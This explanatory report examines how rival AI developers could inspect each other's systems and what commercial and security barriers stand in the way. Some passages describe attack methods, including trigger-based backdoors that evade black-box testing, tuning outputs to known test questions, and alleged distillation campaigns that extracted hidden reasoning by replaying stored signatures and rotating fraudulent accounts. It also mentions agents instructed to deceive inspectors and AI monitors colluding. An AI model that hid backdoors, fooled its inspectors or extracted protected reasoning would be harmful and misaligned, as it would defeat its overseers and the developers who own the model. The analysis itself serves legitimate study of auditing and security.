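# Inspection between rival developers' AI systems: commercial and national-security barriers, and the arrangements proposed to overcome them

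## What inspection between rival AI systems means

An AI agent is a system that acts for a principal, which may be a person, a company or a state. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gives the examples of an agent that holds the keys to a bank account and one that negotiates supply contracts. Such agents will meet agents with other, often competing, principals, and each principal would like to know what the other's agent is going to do. Inspection is any procedure that gives one party evidence about how another party's AI system works, beyond what it learns from ordinary dealings with that system. Inspection is mutual when each party inspects the other's system and each side's access depends on the other's.

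Suppose companies A and B each have spare disk space and an agent that decides whether to share it in a common pool. Tennenholtz (2004) uses a case like this in *Program Equilibrium*. If both agents share, both companies do well. If only A's agent shares, B uses A's disks while keeping its own to itself, and A would have done better not to share. Each agent would share if it could check that the other will, but has no reason to without that check.

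*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses a payoff table for situations like this. Each side gets 3 if both cooperate (open their disks) and 1 if both defect (keep them closed). If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the defector gets 4. A does better by defecting whatever B does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which people often escape because they expect to meet again and cheating now would hurt them later. But some dealings happen only once, and Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that even in repeated ones, a gradual change in conditions can suddenly move everyone from cooperation to defection.

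### Reading, copying and running the other side

A human negotiator can promise to cooperate, but others can't see what she intends. Classical game theory assumes that players have such private thoughts and that these determine their actions, as Critch and Krueger (2020) note in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. Institutions are a little more open. One company can read another's bylaws, an example Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) give in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, though bylaws leave a board much discretion. A program's behavior is determined by its written text, so anyone who holds the file can read it, copy it, and run the copy on invented situations to see what it does. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) proved that simulation makes outcomes that are better for both players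 possible when distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. They also found settings in which simulation leaves both worse off.

Tennenholtz's result is the main reason inspection looks attractive in theory. In it, A and B submit programs instead of choosing actions, and each program can read the other's text before it acts. One such program cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects if they differ. If both companies submit it, the texts match and each company gets 3. If A switches to a different program in the hope of getting 4, the texts no longer match, B's program defects, and A gets at most 1. A pair of programs that can read each other, where neither owner gains by submitting a different one, is called a program equilibrium. The programs cooperate even in a single encounter, without future meetings to enforce cooperation. If they could not read each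 other, the companies would face the original dilemma.

Tennenholtz also showed that in any game, programs that read each other can sustain every achievable outcome that gives each player at least its threat point, which is the lowest payoff the other players could force on it by acting together. The programs again compare texts, and if one player's text differs, the others switch to strategies that hold that player to its threat point.

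Requiring an exact match is very brittle, though. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds whose AI systems each have $10,000 to allocate. Each fund's code might well contain parts specific to its own causes, so the texts would differ even if both funds were willing to cooperate. Later designs tolerate such differences because their programs either look for a proof that the other program will cooperate or simulate that program. Tennenholtz's set-up also assumes that the programs are short, that both sides have agreed on the language, and that one computer compares the texts and then runs those same texts. Two companies start with none of these conditions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) concluded that mutual transparency between agents had yet to find practical applications.

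Outsiders do not always want AI systems to cooperate. Two pricing agents that can verify each other's restraint can more easily fix prices. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) found that greater transparency increased cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments. They treat this as a hazard because they are considering AI systems meant to oversee one another.

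Current AI systems can read code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave language models 239 programs that people had written to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best performer, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and disguised the class names, and 84% when they had also replaced every other name in the code with a meaningless string. Programs that act partly at random were harder to classify. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably do at least as well. But the programs were written in Python, which is meant to be readable by people, and the AI systems that companies now deploy are mostly not made of human-readable code.

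### What there is to inspect

The core of such a system is its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. For agents built this way, *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) treats the weights as the counterpart of source code. They are alike in one respect, since whoever has the weights can run the model. According to Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, an inspector with the weights can also calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, instead of guessing, and can train the model a little further to see whether abilities that its developer tried to suppress come back.

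Researchers who have an agent's weights can probe them, but cannot simply read from them when the agent will defect. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' politics. If a classifier with access to the model's internal activity cannot predict whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against this kind of flattery than a large set of sample conversations. The same test could be applied to a rival's agent, using a classifier to detect which company the agent is dealing with. However, Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024 that thorough analyses existed only for networks doing simple tasks and that scaling them up was an open challenge.

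Tennenholtz's crude comparison checks only whether two programs are identical, so it requires no understanding of how they work and can be applied to weights as well as code. It doesn't help much, because rivals that train their own models will fail it, and two companies that rent the same model will pass it even if they give their copies opposite instructions.

Those instructions are part of the deployment details, meaning everything around the weights in use: the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every task), tools, memory, filters and monitoring. An inspector may learn from the system prompt whether an agent that declines a task lacks the ability or is following an order, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They add that the software around a model can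 change its performance considerably while the model stays the same. For a rival in a negotiation, the system prompt may be the most revealing material, because it can contain the principal's limits and priorities in plain language. It is also the easiest to change. An owner can rewrite it in a minute, leaving the inspector with an outdated version.

An inspector can search the training data for planted examples meant to install hidden behaviour, and can use the data to judge whether an impressive result shows skill or memory. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the example of a unicorn that the language model GPT-4 drew in TikZ, a graphics package for typesetting. The drawing looks less remarkable because the training data may have held many such drawings. The training code shows how the developer shaped the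 model and can save an inspector weeks of setting up experiments. Neither the data nor the code shows how the finished model behaves, because its behaviour emerges from the training run, so someone still has to test it.

Inspectors can also examine logs, which record what the system did and sometimes the reasoning it wrote out along the way. Logs are good evidence of past behavior if the owner hands over all of them rather than a favorable selection, but they are weaker evidence of motives. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models' explanations of their decisions tended not to match the process that produced them.

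### How deep the access goes

Black-box access covers only a model's outputs, while white-box access also covers its weights and internal computation. Casper and colleagues describe levels of access between these two. For rivals, it matters a great deal whether a level lets the inspector take a copy of the model.

| Access | What the inspector can do | What the owner risks |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and study the outputs | Mainly what behaviour gives away |
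| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word | Clues to the model's size and architecture |
| White-box without copying | Run any analysis through the owner's interface | Reconstruction of weights from badly chosen outputs |
| White-box with a full copy | Hold the weights, run the model and alter it | The model itself |

Black-box testing can miss behavior that only a specific input triggers. An agent might open its disks in ten thousand trials but keep them closed whenever a message contains a certain phrase. No finite number of queries rules this out, and Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods are unreliable at finding such backdoors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) still makes black-box access the minimum for any audit, on the ground that its results reflect how the system would behave in practice. That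 seems too generous when the owner has something to hide, because, as Casper and colleagues point out, a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the outputs on exactly those questions.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also observes that, resources aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. A competitor may want access for that reason alone, whereas for a public auditor it is a side effect to manage.

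The labels for levels of access are not standard. Charnock and colleagues count further training on the inspector's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues allow it only at the white-box levels. Two companies that agree to "grey-box inspection" could therefore mean different things by it, and would do better to list the permitted operations. Charnock and colleagues also treat time and information about the model (data, deployment details, internal test results) as separate from access to the model. An inspector with black-box access for a month may learn more than one with complete access for an afternoon. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week.

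### Who does the looking

A company could send its own engineers to inspect a rival's system. They know what to look for and their employer trusts them, but they would then return to building a competing product, where they could use what they had learned.

A neutral party avoids the worst of this, and most existing work on access is about such outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous capabilities. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator with several AI companies as clients could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues think a developer's own employees may be a bigger source of leaks, since competitors are always trying to hire them. Both may be right, and the comparison is reassuring only to a company that has already accepted the risk from its staff.

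The inspector could also be the rival's AI system, which comes closest to Tennenholtz's theory. The owner could let it work in a closed environment, such as sealed hardware (a processor area that the machine's own operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter). The owner could then release a single answer and delete everything else, which is impossible with a human engineer. But an AI inspector reads material that the other side wrote, perhaps to mislead it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested something similar by instructing some agents to deceive when it benefited them, including through the way they presented their code. Over ten runs with the model Kimi K2, the deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents. The result is mildly encouraging for short programs, but it is very weak evidence about weights.

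### What an organiser has to settle

Bucknall and colleagues describe the central conflict as a privacy problem that arises wherever the information one party wants to keep private overlaps with the information the other party needs. They stress that inspectors have secrets too. If the tests run on servers controlled by the model's owner, the owner can record the questions and train its next model on them. In a mutual inspection, each company is both owner and inspector, so each has to list what it wants to keep private and what it needs to know.

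It makes sense, then, to begin with what each side would lose, and then to ask how much the other side has to see. In the disk-space case, B may only need to know whether A's agent will open up when B's does, and answering that might not expose any of A's secrets. The choice of inspector depends on how much has to be seen, because A may accept people for black-box tests whom it would never let near its weights. The next choice is where the inspection takes place, which could be on A's premises, B's, or a third party's, or on sealed hardware.

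An inspection's finding must also be tied to the system in use. B's inspector might spend a month with an agent that opens its disks every time, and A might then deploy a different one. Bucknall and colleagues warn that an owner could switch versions of a model in this way, and they suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing else about it. An identifier helps only if someone can confirm that the running system matches it. Tennenholtz's setup avoids this problem because the computer that compares the programs also runs them.

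## What a company loses when a competitor sees inside its model

If A lets B's engineers examine the agent that manages A's disk space, what they can use afterwards depends on which parts they see. The weights would help B soonest, because they are the finished product. With a copy, B could offer the same service to A's customers or train the model further for its own purposes, without having paid to develop it. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, an article by the US law firm Beck Reed Riden, cites a reported cost of more than $2 billion to develop ChatGPT-5. Governments also have reasons to steal weights, which have more to do with security than with sales.

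Stolen weights go out of date, though. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, has put out major releases about six months apart, according to a source cited in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). At that pace, a copied flagship model might be worth a great deal for a few months and much less after a year.

Training methods and code keep their value longer, since A will use them to build its next model. B could apply a method to its own models without copying any file, and A would have trouble noticing. Methods are also easy to take, because an engineer can remember them. Even learning about A's failed experiments would help B, because it could avoid repeating them.

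Training data can be a legal liability as well as a commercial secret. If B learns which publishers have licensed their archives to A, it can approach the same publishers, or bid against A when the licences expire. If A used books without permission, B has found evidence that would be useful to the authors' lawyers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, settled with authors for $1.5 billion. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, brought up the case. With sums like that at stake, A might hesitate to show its data to anyone, competitor or not.

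Deployment details can reveal A's defences as well as its negotiating limits. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an AI developer that sent Claude more than twelve thousand requests, each testing a different way to make it reveal its hidden reasoning. Most failed, and the developer then scaled up the ones that worked. Someone who had read the specification of Claude's filters could have skipped much of that testing.

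Logs can also contain the secrets of A's customers. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Anthropic could then see live passwords, internal code, and the specifications of one Chinese technology company's main AI programme. If A has promised its customers confidentiality, it can't consent on their behalf to an inspection of its logs.

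A model's raw reasoning is the text it writes before answering. A competitor can train its own model to imitate those steps, and that model learns more from them than from the answer alone. Anthropic therefore has Claude return only a summary of its reasoning. This hinders an inspector, who would want to read the raw reasoning to find out why A's agent opened its disks on Monday and closed them on Tuesday.

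### What a competitor can learn from outputs alone

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, so it requires only black-box access. Developers routinely do it with their own models to make cheaper versions. A team writes a set of questions, has the stronger model (the teacher) answer them, throws out the poor answers, and trains the weaker model (the student) on the rest.

*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents published in The Straits Times, includes a small example of distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them with another OpenAI model, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Reuters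 notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for computing power. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that other models' outputs help mainly with post-training, which refines how a model performs particular tasks, while the basic abilities come from pretraining, which takes far more computation.

The best-documented cases come from Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the company accused three Chinese developers of conducting over 16 million exchanges (a request and its reply) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to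 that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic's September report gave much larger figures, for five campaigns against its Opus models.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | What Anthropic says the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, and saved the text |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Passed customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the replies for training |
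| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Did the same with selected users of coding tools |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Extracted reasoning and had Claude clean it up for training |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude |

The total is about 190 million exchanges, but the periods differ so much that the rows are hard to compare. Alibaba's figure is twelve times DeepSeek's but only about twice as high per day. The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to how much a student model learned. Anthropic says that most of Zhipu's traffic went into cleaning text Zhipu had already collected, and that some of Moonshot's served Moonshot's customers. But Anthropic also reports that in its own research, far-reaching improvements took fewer exchanges than these companies harvested.

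Hiding the reasoning text did not fully protect it. Claude returned a "thinking signature", a reference that let Anthropic's servers look up the full reasoning in later requests. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the signature, opened a new session, and prompted Claude to convert it back into the full text. OpenAI disrupted an attempt to extract protected reasoning from its own models, and VOA reports that OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

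Anthropic has since added restrictions that make such tricks harder. Bans have had less effect, because the accounts came through resellers that could replace them. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool. Instead of using fake accounts, developers can buy chat logs that other people produced with legitimate ones. This is much harder to stop, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

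### Who counted, and what the accused say

Anthropic counted the exchanges on its own servers. For the February campaigns, it attributed them to particular companies using internet addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms that had seen the same actors. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports US limits on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in the result. Even SCSP, a US think tank that wants to protect the American lead, warns in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that such figures are the provider's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them. An outsider would need Anthropic's logs to check them, and developers guard their logs. The paper also gives an earlier Anthropic figure for Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one in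 the September report, so the two figures can't be added.

OpenAI and the White House have also made accusations. OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. The White House made a similar charge in an April memo, which Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

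The US government went further in September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies argued that the scale and sophistication of the campaigns indicate that distillation is the core of these companies' development, not a supplement to it. This doesn't follow, because the number of queries shows how hard a company tried, not how much the answers contributed to its model. Measuring that contribution would require training the same model without the answers.

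Some details in the advisory are also doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used for its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and DeepSeek released R1 early that year. Either the entry is a mistake or the agencies included later versions. They also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. In the same month, Anthropic described the campaigns as aimed at its Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it recounted was by Zhipu, which gave up.

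Moonshot told Chinese media that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, and denied that the gains came from distillation, according to VOA. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September figures, according to *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (Internazionale, 2026). In July, China's Foreign Ministry had already credited the country's progress to "self-reliance" (Gokce, 2026, *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'*). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Commerce responded directly to the joint advisory, calling the allegations groundless and describing distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms.

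The ministry is right that the technique is common, but this doesn't answer the charge that companies used false accounts to get around a ban. The Reuters review is the closest to an outside check, and it supports only part of the American case. It shows that Chinese researchers and companies train on the outputs of American models and often write about it openly. Reuters found disagreement about how much this practice explains Chinese progress. A US official called industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor among several. Large-scale collection seems likely to have taken place, but it is much less clear how much of any Chinese model's performance came from it.

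Even so, A has reason to limit what B's inspectors can ask. An evaluation with ten thousand questions would be fairly modest, yet that is twice the number of o1 answers that the Shanghai team selected. Answers that were all about sharing disk space would give B little it could use in a general-purpose model, but answers that ranged over programming and mathematics and included full reasoning would give B a training set.

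A's precautions against distillation could also distort B's test results. The three agencies advise American developers to subtly alter their models' responses when they suspect distillation. If B's inspection looks like distillation, A's defences may give the inspectors misleading answers, even if A never meant to deceive them.

### What trade-secret law can protect

Even if a company cannot keep a competitor from seeing something, it may still be able to stop the competitor from using it. In the United States, the company can sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. It has to prove that it had a trade secret, that the defendant misappropriated it, and that this caused or threatened damage.

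Information qualifies as a trade secret under the Act if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. Weights on a restricted server, which a few employees can reach under strict rules, should easily qualify. A system prompt that the agent will repeat to anyone who asks is much harder to defend as a trade secret.

Rebecca Trinidad, who had no lawyer, sued OpenAI for taking what she described as her proprietary AI frameworks, which she had developed in ChatGPT. In the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint*, the judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California reasoned that using ChatGPT this way meant disclosing the frameworks to OpenAI, which had no duty to keep them confidential. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, such disclosure ends the owner's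 right. Trinidad replied that OpenAI's terms made her the owner of ChatGPT's output, but the judge held that ownership did not help her because the information also had to be secret. She also argued that the terms were coercive, but the judge answered that she had agreed to the disclosure by accepting them, whether or not the contract was enforceable.

IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) describes the Trinidad ruling as the first to deal directly with disclosure to a generative AI platform. *AI in Litigation* (Collier, Glenn and Swart, 2026) reports that other courts have since cited it, and warns that the loss of protection may be irreversible. The case was easy because Trinidad had not alleged any measures to keep her frameworks secret, but the rule behind it is decades old and applies to rivals as well. If A demonstrates its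 training method to B without a confidentiality agreement, it may lose the right to stop B or anyone else from using the method, because what it showed is no longer a trade secret.

A confidentiality agreement fixes this part of the problem. B promises before the inspection to use the information only for that purpose, and A can then argue that it took reasonable measures to keep it secret. The agreement would normally specify who may see the material and what they have to return or destroy.

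If developer B inspects developer A's model and promises not to use what it learns, A will have difficulty finding out whether B has kept that promise. Suppose B's agent becomes much better at using tools three months after the inspection. B may have copied A's method, or its own engineers may have had the same idea. The evidence is in B's code and training records, which B guards as closely as A guards its own, so A would have to persuade a court to let it see them. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* identifies proof of use as one of the hardest questions in such cases.

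The article commented on xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI, which never reached that question. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused OpenAI of poaching its employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case for the second time and did not allow xAI to amend its complaint again. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her finding that asking a new hire about past work does not amount to encouraging theft. Another article from the same law firm, Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, adds that xAI had alleged only that OpenAI received what one recruit presented, which was not enough. Inspectors who have A's permission do nothing wrong by looking, so A would have to show that they later used or disclosed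 what they saw.

An agreement also cannot make B's engineers forget which of A's ideas worked, and some of them will eventually take jobs at companies that have not signed it.

Distillation is even harder to fit into trade secret law. Beck Reed Riden considers it an open question whether information extracted from a model's answers can be a trade secret, because the developer sells those answers to the public. Developers rely instead on their terms of service. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of outputs to train competing models, but a contract is difficult to enforce against someone who signed up under a false name.

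### Arrow's paradox

Suppose company A has a training method that would save its competitor B $10 million, and offers to sell it for $4 million. B can't tell whether the method works, or whether its own engineers already use it, until A explains it. Once A explains it, B has the method and no longer needs to pay. If A won't explain first and B won't pay first, there is no sale, even though both would have gained. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962, and it is now called Arrow's information paradox.

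A confidentiality agreement also helps here, but B may not want to sign one. If B already uses something similar, looking at A's version could expose B to a lawsuit over its own work. So B has to accept a legal risk before it knows whether the secret is worth anything.

In a mutual inspection, two companies exchange access to their models, and neither can judge beforehand whether the trade is fair. If company A is a year ahead in training methods, it gives away far more than it receives, and it may discover this only after company B's engineers have finished their inspection. A company that believes it is ahead will therefore tend to refuse, and its rival may infer that belief from the refusal.

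The paradox is less of an obstacle to inspection than to selling secrets, because B only needs to know how A's agent will behave, and A would gladly tell B that for free. But B has no reason to believe A, and the evidence that would convince B (the weights, the reasoning text) is itself valuable. Under a proposal called NDAI agreements, an AI system inside sealed hardware would look at the secret and delete it if the two sides made no deal.

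### Developers that publish their weights

Some developers put their weights online for anyone to download, which seems to weaken the case for secrecy. Tom's Hardware notes that many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their flagship models closed. Chen and Li cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, showing that Chinese models had more weekly usage than American ones for nineteen weeks in a row. This is only weak evidence that openness is profitable, since heavy usage doesn't guarantee profit and not every Chinese model is open.

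These companies usually publish the weights and a paper describing them. In 2025 DeepSeek released R1's weights and an account of its training method, but not the training data or code, which outside developers led by the company Hugging Face set out to reconstruct. OpenAI also publishes the weights of some smaller models, but not those of its best ones. The joint advisory lists one of the smaller models, gpt-oss-20b, among those that Moonshot drew on, although anyone may download it.

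The developers probably have legal and commercial reasons for withholding their training data, methods and code. Publishing the data would show copyright holders what to sue over and, if Anthropic's allegations are true, would also reveal a good deal of text written by Claude. The methods and code will go into the next model, which each company hopes will put it ahead again. Publishing the weights, by contrast, attracts users, and the developer can still earn money by running the model for people who don't own the hardware. The Allen Institute for AI does publish the data and code for its OLMo models along with the weights, but it is a non-profit.

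So a company can do business with its weights public, at least under some conditions, though Anthropic and OpenAI might not be able to. They have to recover enormous investments by selling access to models that nobody else can run, and if the accusations of distillation are even partly right, some open developers have kept their costs down by drawing on closed models. Still, a company that refuses all inspection because its weights are too valuable to show should have to explain why its position differs from Moonshot's. If it refuses only to show its training data or methods, it is doing much the same as the open developers.

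If A and B both used open-weight models, each could download the other's and run any white-box test without permission. They would still need to see each other's deployment details, because published weights don't show which model is answering. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot passed requests to Claude while its customers believed they were talking to Kimi. Studying Kimi's weights would not have revealed this.

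## Why governments treat access to frontier models as a security matter

A developer loses sales when a competitor copies its model's weights. Governments worry more about who else might get a copy and what they would do with it. Their concern is mainly with frontier models, the most capable of their time. When the US Commerce Department announced export controls on weights in January 2025, it cited chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance among its reasons, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* (2025).

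A developer that sells access over the internet can block requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can't do this for a copy on someone else's machines. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, found that someone who stole a model's weights would need only its architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal, and enough computing power to run it, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. The developer can't cancel stolen weights as it could a stolen password, and RAND counted at least one leading model that had already leaked irreversibly. These theft risks don't apply to models whose weights are already published.

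### Inspectors as a route to theft

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, most of which attackers had already used against other targets. A dishonest inspector could use some of these, such as misusing approved access or leaving a small device in the building. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. An honest inspector is also a risk, because a spy agency that can't reach the developer's staff can bribe, threaten or hack the inspector instead. Remote inspection avoids the visit but needs a network connection, which attackers can also target.

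RAND sorts defences into five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop. Each level also requires everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | A measure that would affect inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | A log of who has used sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Restricted and logged visits to data centres |
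| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Contact with the weights only through software that hinders copying |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | No personal devices near the weights, and a hardware limit on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone, and a completely isolated network |

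An operation of the kind in the last row might involve a thousand experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

SL2 does not cover insiders, so a company that gives inspectors an insider's access needs at least SL3. Under SL3, the software that controls access to the weights should allow only simple operations, but a white-box inspector may want to run an analysis that nobody had thought of when the software was written. RAND's experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, and even five inspectors would be a large addition to a group that small.

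Limits on outgoing data could make inspection safer. A one-terabyte file would take about twelve days to send at one megabyte per second, and more than three years at ten kilobytes per second. An inspector's verdict could be sent almost instantly at either speed. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work. White-box inspectors might agree with the second group, since records of a model's internal activity can be very large.

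Limits of this kind do not protect training methods. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. RAND proposes a separate set of five levels for protecting such knowledge and lists 44 ways to steal it.

### How secure developers are now

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible because no one could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with the products and methods then on the market. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) offered a first version of the requirements for reaching that level, so it seems unlikely that any developer had already reached it.

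There is little public evidence about the lower levels. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers do not publicly state their level, so she gave her own estimate. She said weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, though she expected developers to increasingly keep them inside data centres. A developer with weights on laptops would not meet even RAND's description of SL2, in which weights are stored only on servers.

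This weakens the security case for refusing inspection, at least for some companies. If a foreign intelligence service can already get A's weights from a laptop, keeping B's inspectors out protects A much less than it appears to. But B has a good reason to keep A's inspectors out, because whatever they learn will be only as safe as A's computers.

### What a state would reveal about itself

Inspectors can do harm without copying anything. Suppose two rival states each have an AI agent that manages military supplies, and they agree to inspect each other's agents. Inspectors would learn from the tools and system prompt what the other army trusts its agent to do. With white-box access, they could also work out which inputs make the agent fail, and their government could save those inputs for a war. They would also learn roughly how far ahead or behind the other side was.

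States have long hidden their weaknesses as carefully as their strengths. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) cites a 1932 memorandum in which the British Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The Admiralty could accept this only as long as other countries did not know. Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that inspections would show the French how little they could rely on that promise. US officials in the same period worried that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

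### Why arms control is rare

Two states that both stopped arming could often keep the same balance of power for less money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think there must be another reason, because a state could prove its good faith by opening every suspicious site. They argue that inspectors who can see enough to catch cheating also see other things that the inspectors' government can use in a war or an arms race.

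They model this mathematically with one state that may arm in secret and another that monitors it. In each period the first state can spend an amount *k* on arming, which succeeds with probability *λ*. If the attempt fails, the monitoring state detects it with probability *τ*. If it succeeds, the first state announces its new weapon, because a secret weapon gives it no bargaining power. The first state loses the benefits of the deal once its attempt is detected or its weapon is announced.

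Let *S* be the most that the monitoring state can offer for compliance, which is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. Let *G* be what the first state gains from having the weapon, compared with its position after punishment. Leaving aside the discount on future payoffs, the deal deters cheating if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is what the first state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. For example, suppose the weapon is worth 100, the attempt costs 1 and has a 10% chance of success, and the deal is worth 30. Cheating then has an expected gain of 9, so the chance of losing the deal has to be at least 30% to deter it. The monitoring state would therefore have to detect about 22% of failed attempts, or about 59% if the weapon were worth 200.

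Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, the security requirement. The more inspectors learn, the better their state would do if it attacked or started arming itself, and at some point it would rather do that than keep the deal. In the model, this happens when the deal is worth less than what the monitoring state could gain by exploiting its knowledge plus what the other state could gain by expelling the inspectors and arming openly.

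If spies and satellites can meet the transparency requirement, the two states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise, they can make a deal only if the minimum transparency required is no higher than the maximum the first state can safely allow. If that maximum is a 40% chance of detection, a deal is possible when the weapon is worth 100, because any level from 22% to 40% will do, but not when it is worth 200, because the minimum is then above 40%.

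Surprisingly, the result implies that temptation to cheat prevents a deal only when inspection is also dangerous. If inspections would reveal cheating and nothing else, a deal always exists, however tempting the weapon is.

Coe and Vaynman's historical cases fit this quite well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, because spies could count ships that took years to build in the open. They could not agree on limits for aircraft or armies, which would have required inspectors. In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for medium-range missiles, then realised it couldn't accept them on its own soil. It signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in 1987 after the two agreed on narrower inspection procedures.

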